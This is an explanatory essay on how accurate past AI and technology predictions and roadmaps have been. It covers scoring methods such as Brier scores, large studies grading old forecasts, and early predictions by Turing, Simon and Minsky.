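# The accuracy of AI predictions and technology roadmaps, and what it implies for roadmaps to superintelligence

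## What predictions and roadmaps claim, and how they are scored

Technology forecasting is the practice of predicting what machines will be able to do, and when. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) defines a forecast as a prediction about the invention, timing, performance or rate of spread of a machine, material or process. Forecasting became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people, and its founders and many outsiders have made predictions about it since 1950. In the 2020s, companies and researchers have also published dated plans for reaching machines far more capable than any person through a series of engineering steps. How much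 confidence such a plan deserves depends partly on the accuracy of earlier predictions and plans, which can be measured in more than one way.

### Predictions, forecasts, targets and roadmaps

A prediction is a statement that something will happen, usually by a stated date. The lead time is the time between the statement and that date. A forecast is a prediction that states its uncertainty as a probability, a range of years, or a median date (the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened). A target is a date or value that an organisation aims to meet, whether or not it expects to. A roadmap is a published, ordered list of technical steps towards a goal, usually with dates. A milestone is one of these steps, together with a test for whether anyone has reached it.

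A missed target is not necessarily a failed forecast, though people often treat it as one. A recent case shows the difference. In October 2025, Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, announced the goal of an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. He called this "plausible" and gave no probability, at least in the words that appear in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI reached the intern goal on time under its own definition, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

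If OpenAI had missed its target, the cause might have been poor planning or bad luck, but nobody could have said that a forecast was wrong, because plausible things often fail to happen. A miss would have been real evidence against Altman's judgement if he had put the chance at 95%, whereas at 30% a miss would have been the likelier outcome. He gave no probability, so OpenAI's success earns it credit for the engineering but very little for foresight.

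A manager who wants a team to move fast may sensibly set an ambitious target, such as a date the team has a one-in-three chance of meeting. Setting a target can also make it more likely to be met, as when chip makers and their suppliers planned around a shared schedule.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions about AI into four types: dates and outcomes; scenarios, or what will follow if certain conditions hold; plans, or claims that carrying out a certain programme will achieve a certain goal; and general claims about the field, such as that AI is impossible. A roadmap is a plan with dates attached, and it can fail in ways that a bare date cannot. The steps may take longer than scheduled, or they may all succeed on time without achieving the goal because the plan left something out. If nobody does the work,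 the plan remains untested. One of the paper's examples is the proposal to reach AI by copying a person's brain in fine detail and running the copy as software. A decade in which nobody attempts this tells us little about whether it would work.

### Vague end points

Many of the predictions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Older texts often just call this "AI". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

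Both definitions leave graders to decide whether to compare the system with an average adult or a specialist, whether it must do every task or only most desk work, and whether it counts if it costs more than a person doing the same work. Two graders who agree on every fact about the machines could still date the arrival of AGI years apart if they decide these questions differently. Superintelligence is harder to grade because people have to judge work beyond their own ability, at least where no proof or experiment settles the matter.

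Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, suspect that most attempts to forecast AI had fared badly partly because they were vague. The forecasts were usually about machine intelligence in general, for which the researchers knew of no metric. They contrast this with chess, where players have Elo ratings calculated from their results against other rated players. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line to predict that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year.

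Readers can sharpen a vague claim after it is made. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, recommend reducing every prediction to something that observation could contradict. They mention a writer who expected an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which readers can't check until they work out what would count as one. The sharpened claim is usually weaker than the original, though, and its author may disown it. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. A machine could outperform every human in every situation that a human will ever meet without contradicting this, so the argument rules out almost nothing, even though it sounds like a proof that AI cannot exist.

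Forecasters can make a prediction precise in advance by stating it as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems. However, a high score may not mean that a system has the ability people had in mind when they chose the tasks.

### Ways of scoring

The National Research Council prefers to judge a forecast by whether the people who used it made better decisions than they would have made without it. That standard is reasonable for a planning office but hard to apply to the public record, since nobody knows what readers would otherwise have done. Most assessments therefore stick to accuracy.

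The simplest method scores a prediction as a hit if the event happened by the predicted date and as a miss if it didn't. This method doesn't require probabilities, so it works on predictions from old books and interviews. But it counts a prediction that came true a month late the same as one that never came true.

Measuring a prediction's error in years is more lenient, and often more informative. In a 1999 book, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predictions based on exponential trends, expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009. A critic called this "laughably wrong". Kurzweil (2010) replied in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that IBM was already building such a machine and would start it up in 2012. On that schedule, the prediction was off by about three years, on a lead time of ten. The error in speed looks much worse, because the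 fastest computer in 2010 still ran at roughly an eighth of the predicted rate. Both descriptions are correct, because a modest error in time is a large error in quantity on a steep exponential curve. An assessor who reports only one can make the same prediction look good or absurd.

The method is limited because an error in years can be calculated only for an event that has happened. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. If a computer passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil argues that his own prediction, four years off, would be much closer to the truth than that of a sceptic who expected it to take centuries. That is fair, but Kapor's side of the bet is only that no computer will pass by 2029. It gives no date for when one will, so there is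 no error to compare with Kurzweil's.

When forecasters state probabilities, one can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. A single forecast cannot show calibration, and ten are barely enough. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance, seven will happen on average, but five or nine would not be unusual. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing which events are more likely than others. If 30% of an industry's milestones arrive on time, someone who gives every milestone a 30% chance is well calibrated but has no idea which schedules are sound.

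The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950, takes account of both things. In its usual form for yes-or-no events it is

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Here are three invented forecasts:

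| Event, within the year | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new rocket reaches orbit | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| A driverless taxi service opens in a certain city | 0.6 | No (0) | 0.36 |
| A program wins a certain mathematics contest | 0.2 | No (0) | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. A bolder forecaster might give the same events 100%, 100% and 0%. Both forecasters would be on the right side of 50% for two of the three events, so they would tie on a count of hits and misses. But the bolder forecaster's squared errors would be 0, 1 and 0, giving a score of 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

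The squaring also removes any reason for forecasters to state a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) depends on the event, and is tiny for things that are nearly certain either way. Brier scores are therefore only comparable between people who answered the same questions, or at least equally hard ones. Nobody can compute them for most older predictions, because an author who wrote decades ago that machines "will" do something gave no probability, and reading "will" as 100% is probably unfair.

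### Distortions in the record

Even a good scoring rule can mislead if the sample of predictions is skewed. People like to repeat predictions that failed spectacularly, but few outside the field have heard of Russell and Norvig's chess extrapolation, which was right to the year. Kurzweil complains that one commentator picked out three accurate predictions and five false ones from a list that he puts at 147. Admirers can be just as selective in the other direction. Fixing the sample before looking at the outcomes helps. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled it by searching the literature systematically. Even so, the database includes only what people chose to publish, and someone with a striking date in mind has more reason to publish than someone who has no idea.

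Quotations also change or lose their context as people repeat them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, disputed a widely repeated quotation attributed to him in a 1970 magazine. Armstrong and Sotala begin their classification with an unnamed Boeing engineer's remark that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than a certain ten-seat airliner, but give no date or source. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards. He objects that critics marked this false without including the passage that shows he meant devices for phone calls, directions and similar services. Because predictors also reinterpret their own words, Armstrong and colleagues advise scoring the text as originally written and ignoring what its author later claimed to have meant.

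Predictions that have not yet fallen due distort the record in a less obvious way. Suppose that in 2000, ten people predicted when some invention would appear, and their dates fell at ten-year intervals from 2010 to 2100. If the invention still doesn't exist in 2026, a grader can score only the first two predictions, and both are wrong. Until an event happens, every prediction of it that has fallen due was too early, and none can yet be shown to be too late. We would therefore see a long run of premature predictions whether the remaining forecasters were too optimistic, about right or much too cautious. This matters in AI because lead times are long. Over a third of the dated predictions in the Wang and Potter database placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, so many of those made in the 2000s fall due only between about 2015 and 2035.

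Finally, a grader has to decide what counts as fulfilment. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 people would create the majority of text by dictating to speech recognition software. In 2010 he graded this "partially correct" because dictation apps had just become popular on phones and would spread, though he conceded that dictation did not account for the majority of text. Graders who agree on these facts can still score the prediction differently. A strict grader would mark it false because it specified a majority, while a lenient one would give it half marks or better because the technology had arrived and was catching on.

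Such choices add up over a whole book. Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) as correct or "essentially correct". The 127 included 12 that he expected to come true within a year or two, but not the speech prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports another self-assessment, in which he scored 102 out of 108 (94%). Armstrong and colleagues split the same material into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who were to accept anything that had come true by 2011. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, a separate group of volunteers from the site Youtopia judged 30% true and 57% false, though they worked without blinding or randomisation.

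So even the number of predictions in the book depended on who was counting. A percentage alone does not measure skill, since anyone can score 100% by predicting the obvious. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. But the gap between that figure and the score Kurzweil gave himself lowered their opinion of him as a forecaster, because it suggested to them that he was not learning from his misses.

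## What large samples of old technology forecasts show

Kurzweil is only one author, and an unusually bold one. Other researchers have graded long lists of predictions by professional forecasters, or collections from many authors. The share judged correct ranges from 3% to 76% across studies, and much of this spread comes from differences in the kinds of statements graded and in what counted as success.

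### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts independently rate the forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant that the forecast had come true, with 1 reserved for remarkable predictions. A 3 meant that it had not come true yet but might, a 4 that it was wrong, and a 5 that the expert found it baffling. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

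Because the scores were averaged, a forecast would pass if four experts gave it a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, even though half the panel thought it had not happened. The experts disagreed mostly about loosely worded forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". They largely agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including health, materials, defence and aerospace. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with about half or less in every other field. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasting to homes, and multiple applications for lasers. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts concerned human hibernation, and the other two were cheap ground-based missile defence and the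 use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later reviewed this work in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). He did not regrade the list, because he thought Albright's method reasonable enough that doing so would add little. He was more interested in how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which might mean only that they thought most of the items fairly likely. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given everything on the first list a probability above 83%, since they considered the second list less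 likely.

On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. If they had put 90% on each item and 45% came true, their Brier score would be about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. The reading is uncertain because they also said their book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer applies to the book's broad scenarios, not to the list.

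It is harder to say whether 45% is a good hit rate, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to put probabilities on the same 100 items for comparison.

### Whether and when

The largest collection comes from a 2012 study for the US Department of Defense by the Tauri Group, a consultancy whose space and technology arm is now BryceTech. According to the trade site New Space Economy, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 government, industry and university documents. They judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and checked 1,055 of these against later evidence. A forecast that fails unnoticed probably leaves fewer documents behind than one that comes true, so the checked sample may somewhat overstate the forecasters' accuracy.

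Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a random guess. Extending a numerical trend, such as a cost or performance curve, worked best, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than medium- and long-term ones. The team also tried and failed to build a model that could predict a forecast's accuracy from its recorded attributes. A sound method and a short lead time improve a forecaster's odds, but much of the difference between accurate and inaccurate forecasts was due to either chance or factors the team had not recorded.

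Members of the same team reached similar results in a journal article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). They examined nine attributes and found that only method and lead time had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on consulting experts had the highest number of events that actually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting timing. The experts may have chosen events that were more likely to happen. Still, if the pattern is real, a technology roadmap drawn up by specialists deserves more trust for its list of steps than for its dates.

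Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it, which goes against the common belief that technology forecasters are habitually too optimistic. However, this result may not count predictions of events that never happened.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, against 14% of those with longer lead times. Yet when Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, graded forecasts with lead times of 20 years or more, the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

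Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s and around 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an army project and a novel. They left out anything too vague to assess. If a source said that a technology might be possible by 2020 if research went well, they rewrote the statement as a flat assertion. Ten senior army scientists then supplied 637 ratings, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Where the ratings differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the raters who knew the field best.

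The two results are much less contradictory than they look, because the studies defined success very differently. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. Suppose someone in 2000 predicted a certain kind of armed drone for 2020, and the first one flew in 2008. The permitted window is 2014 to 2026, so the forecast fails because it was too cautious. Under Kott and Perconti's rules, the same forecast is entirely true because the drone existed by 2020.

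Those rules were also generous about what counted as existing. A technology passed if any developed country had built and qualified a working system, if someone offered it for sale, or if it was in use, even experimentally. The rationale was that an army's decision to buy a weapon in quantity depends on politics and wars as much as on engineering. That is sensible for a research manager, but this test is far easier to pass than one that requires widespread use. Kurzweil's prediction about dictating text, for example, would have passed easily if it had required only a working product. The study also appeared two years before the deadline, so the graders had to judge the forecasts early.

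Kott and Perconti calculated accuracy in two other ways. It was 81% when they counted every statement that scored at least 0.5 as a hit, and 89% when they counted every statement that pointed to an area of real progress and continuing investment. The 89% figure measures whether the forecasts would have guided research spending sensibly, and it is almost no help in judging whether their dates were right.

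### Science fiction writers and futurists

In 2022 Arb Research, a small research firm, graded predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, drawn from about a third of their non-fiction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had commissioned the work and chose the three because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right about the future. Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky's assessment in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) was slightly more favorable.

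Karnofsky gives counts for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Arb sorted these predictions into right, wrong, and a third class for ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the third class. The last column below counts everything in that class as wrong, which is harsher than most graders would be.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, third class left out | Share right, third class counted as wrong |
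|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy ones, such as that nobody would invent time travel.

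Most of the predictions had no clear date. For these, Arb usually filled in the average lead time of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table were hard, explicitly dated predictions about technology itself.

Dan Luu, a programmer, found much lower accuracy in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were concrete and old enough to check. Kurzweil got 7% (4 out of 59), the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, presented the review as a rebuttal of Karnofsky and Arb.

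Luu and Arb disagree partly because they use different grading rules. Luu scores predictions as written, counts a near miss as a miss, and excludes statements that something "may" happen because no outcome could contradict them. Arb marked as correct Asimov's remark that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" come into full use, which Luu would have excluded.

Even graders who accept the same rules disagree about what a forecast means. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel was waiting at his readers' front door, cash on delivery. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Arb's data collector took this to mean cheap commercial trips, which have not happened, while another commenter took it to mean that the technology would be ready for anyone willing to fund it. The same commenter persuaded Arb to change another grade from "right" to "ambiguous", for Heinlein's forecast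 that a central electronic brain would control all aircraft, but still thought that forecast was completely wrong.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI language models to repeat a small part of the exercise on one Asimov article, with a version of Arb's scale. The models and Arb's graders gave identical scores to seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out. The models tended to grade more harshly, even though Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring their grading closer to Arb's.

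Differences in grading rules and in how predictions were read don't explain the whole gap. Luu accepts that the science fiction writers would still score well above the futurists under stricter grading, as they do in the last column of the table. The two reviews mostly graded different people, and those Luu graded were more inclined to base all their predictions on one or two big ideas, especially accelerating growth.

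Kurzweil is the only forecaster whom Karnofsky and Luu both discuss. Armstrong organised a second round of grading, for the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Of the volunteers' ratings, 52% were "false", and false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by nearly three to one. Karnofsky still places Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that pooling the ratings is misleading because volunteers could skip any prediction they liked. When the ratings are averaged for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 predictions round to "true", while 32 round to "false". This measure is strict, because a single dissenting rating can pull an average out of the "true" band, but it is equally strict about "false", so its strictness does not explain the imbalance.

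Luu attributes successful predictions to deep knowledge of the subject. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on nine predictions about computing, most of them five to ten years ahead, and Microsoft foresaw in 1990s memos that the web browser could rival Windows as a platform. But Luu acknowledges in the review that he picked these comparison cases from memory because they had done well, so they make his explanation plausible but don't test it.

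Karnofsky and Luu were also asking different questions. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI might make this the most important century in history, and critics had told him that nobody can see so far ahead, so he wanted to know whether long-range prediction is hopeless. It isn't if thoughtful amateurs are right about 40% of the time on questions that were not obvious. Luu wanted to know whether to believe a particular futurist's vision. Even a hit rate of 40% would be a poor reason to believe it, and a rate of 7% counts against it.

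### Why information technology came out ahead

The gap Albright found between computing and everything else appeared again in the military forecasts. Kott and Perconti sorted the forecast statements into seven categories and combined these into two groups, with 38 statements about information and 43 about physical effects.

| Category | Group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | Information | 0.95 |
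| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 0.94 |
| Command and control | Information | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | Physical | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | Physical | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | Physical | 0.50 |

The information group averaged 0.87 and the physical group 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time when half-true statements count as hits, and about 3.5% of the time when they don't. The evidence is weaker than these percentages imply, because the calculation assumes 81 independent forecasts and the forecasts came from five sources that often discussed the same technologies.

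The bottom row also includes a forecast that electromagnetic guns would fly on a gunship and another that no ground or air platform would have them, as well as a similar pair about lasers. At least one forecast in each pair had to be wrong, but even if all four had scored zero, leaving them out would raise the physical average only to about 0.72. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they could not explain why from their data. Three studies have found a difference in this direction, so it is probably real.

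Part of the gap must be due to some forecasts being easier than others. Businesses already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use of computers" only required that use to spread, whereas human hibernation needed a biological discovery that nobody knew how to make. Kott and Perconti's standard may also have favoured information systems, since building one experimental sensor or program is usually cheaper than building one tank. Neither they nor Albright had anyone rate how hard each forecast looked when its author made it, so nobody can work out how much of the gap would remain between equally hard forecasts.

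Albright's explanation is that electronics were already becoming more capable and less expensive in 1967, as in Moore's law of chip improvement, and that both trends continued for decades. The military table fits this explanation fairly well. Within the physical group, the statements about weapons for unseen targets scored best, and they mostly concern guidance, drones and target recognition, which use the same cheap electronics. The lowest-scoring category includes laser, electromagnetic and radio-frequency weapons, which needed other kinds of advances.

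The effects of better evidence and steady trends on forecast accuracy are hard to separate, because fields with long records of measured improvement have often improved steadily. One of Luu's examples suggests that good data alone is not enough for an accurate forecast. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. The available statistics showed annual growth of about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration.

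Steady trends therefore have the most support of the three explanations, and easier questions add an unknown amount. But the advantage is narrower than the phrase "information technology" implies. Luu's futurists wrote a lot about computers and did badly, often because they misjudged the consequences of a trend. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020.

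Arb's counts show a similar weakness in predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Across the three writers, excluding unclear cases, 35% of these predictions were right (61 of 173), compared with 51% of predictions about what technology could do (110 of 216). All three writers had a lower success rate on the economic and cultural predictions. A forecaster who correctly predicts what a machine will be able to do may still be wrong about who will use it and how soon.

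All of these studies grade only the predictions people made, not the developments they missed. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon that nobody foresaw as from one that never arrived. Information technology may look less predictable once missed developments are counted. In *Technological predictions*, an informal reading of forecasts from 1903 to 1970, Wang found that most forecasts made after 1950 failed, except those about communications, yet that people had not foreseen mobile phones, the internet or software. The last claim is a little too sweeping, since in 1964 Clarke described a world, perhaps fifty years off, in which people could reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were.

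## Predictions by the founders of AI, 1950 to 1975

Few of the forecasts in those large samples concern machine intelligence. The founders of AI research did predict it, and later writers often quote them to argue that nobody should trust AI forecasts. Most of these predictions rested on the judgement of an expert, who looked at the programs of the time, considered what they lacked, and named a date.

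### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing made one of the earliest and most exact predictions. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he described the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He predicted that by about 2000, a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

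Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, so a billion digits seemed enough to him. He also thought that the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already, so the remaining problem was programming. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce about a billion (1,000 × 365 × 50 × 60 ≈ 1.1 billion). This calculation does not support his predicted date, because he assumed the fifty years and worked out the number of programmers from it. He hoped for a quicker method, and suggested writing a simple "child" program and teaching it.

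*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator typed to a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then picked the human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used internet slang. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56% with the same instructions. Without the persona, the two systems scored 36% and 38%, which would still meet Turing's threshold. That threshold was fairly low, though, since ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included as a check on the interrogators, scored 23%.

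A program may have reached the 30% mark a little earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* disputes 2014 press reports that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes an online experiment in which one version of GPT-4 reached about 50% over 855 games, but in an easier format where the interrogator had only one partner and no human to compare it with. Turing's fifty-year forecast came true 23 to 25 years late, depending on the format. His storage estimate was much further off. Even at one binary digit each, the 405 billion adjustable numbers in LLaMa-3.1-405B would need about 400 times the storage he allowed.

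Turing was much more cautious in a 1952 radio discussion, where he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in his test with no questions barred. The interrogators in 2025 could ask whatever they liked, but the typical game had only eight messages. If that counts as "no questions barred", Turing's 1950 prediction was 25 years too optimistic and his 1952 prediction was at least 27 years too pessimistic.

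### Simon's four predictions of 1957

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had helped write one of the first programs that could find proofs in logic. In November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of American operations researchers, and the two men published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958; long extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). As evidence, Simon listed a few working programs: one could learn to tell a letter A from an O, one designed small electric motors, one played checkers fairly well, and several could play rudimentary chess. He warned that such programs were "still very few", then made four predictions for the next ten years.

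Simon's first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it. No computer has held the title, but only people are eligible, which Simon's exception covers. Most graders count Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 as the predicted event, thirty years after the deadline. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a contemporary who read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed "because I knew too much about chess".

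Simon's second prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. When this came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that result is important enough, the prediction came true 29 years after its deadline. A very strict grader could still object that the program didn't discover the theorem, because people had already conjectured it.

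The third prediction, that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music written by a computer, has no agreed date of fulfilment because Simon named no critics and set no threshold. He had already heard from "a competent judge" that music by the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was aesthetically interesting, so a lenient grader could say the prediction had nearly come true before he made it.

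The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) explain that a program which solves problems as a person does is a theory of that person's behaviour, because it predicts which problems the person will solve and how long each will take. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists accepted Simon and Newell's hypothesis only after they had become used to processing data on personal computers, which puts acceptance well after 1967. Whether most theories ever took this form depends on whether describing memory or attention in terms borrowed from computing counts.

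In an email exchange with Rapaport four decades later, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). That is defensible as a judgement about where computing was heading, but all four predictions were for "within ten years", and at least the chess prediction plainly missed that deadline. Fye and colleagues also found, in a much larger sample, that experts were better at predicting which events would happen than when.

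### Chess as a stand-in for intelligence

The chess prediction had the widest implications, because many early researchers thought that mastering chess would lead to solving all the other problems in AI. In 1983, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled that the field's first generation believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. If such principles existed, researchers could find them in chess as easily as anywhere and then apply them to other problems. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their original texts, quotes this passage and suggests that the belief encouraged some of the optimism.

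It was reasonable to expect that a machine capable of difficult intellectual work would soon manage everyday tasks too, because people were the only example available. Someone who plays excellent chess can nearly always hold a conversation and find the way home as well. Computers were also doing long calculations that had previously taken highly skilled people, and Armstrong and colleagues argue that nobody then had reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence was much harder. In fact it was. High-level reasoning turned out to take little computing power, while seeing and moving, which people do without effort, take an enormous amount. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

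Deep Blue won by searching through vast numbers of chess positions, a method that did little for language or vision. Another 28 years passed before GPT-4.5's result in the Turing test. Turing had not been sure that chess was the right place to start. He noted that many people favoured it, but thought researchers should also try giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English as one teaches a child. Russell and Norvig's extrapolation gave the right year for the chess victory, but that year was decades too early for general AI.

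### General AI according to Simon, Minsky and Good

In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". This is one of the most quoted early predictions, and it comes from a passage about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face. Muehlhauser thinks this makes it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI.

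However, the context softens Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one. People can keep a job that a machine would do better, as long as the machine is even more useful elsewhere. But Simon still predicted that machines would be capable of doing all work, and in 1980 they were not.

In 1961, Minsky, then 33, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, but the "may" makes this prediction hard to call wrong. He was much more confident in 1967, when he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that people would have substantially solved the problem of creating AI. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction failed.

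In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach attributed a far more extreme prediction to Minsky in *Life* magazine, reporting that he expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher Darrach interviewed, said that Darrach described demonstrations that never happened.

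This doesn't establish what Minsky believed in 1970. He later said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of AI, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of that line back only to 1981. It is fairest to set aside the *Life* quotation and judge Minsky on what he wrote in 1967.

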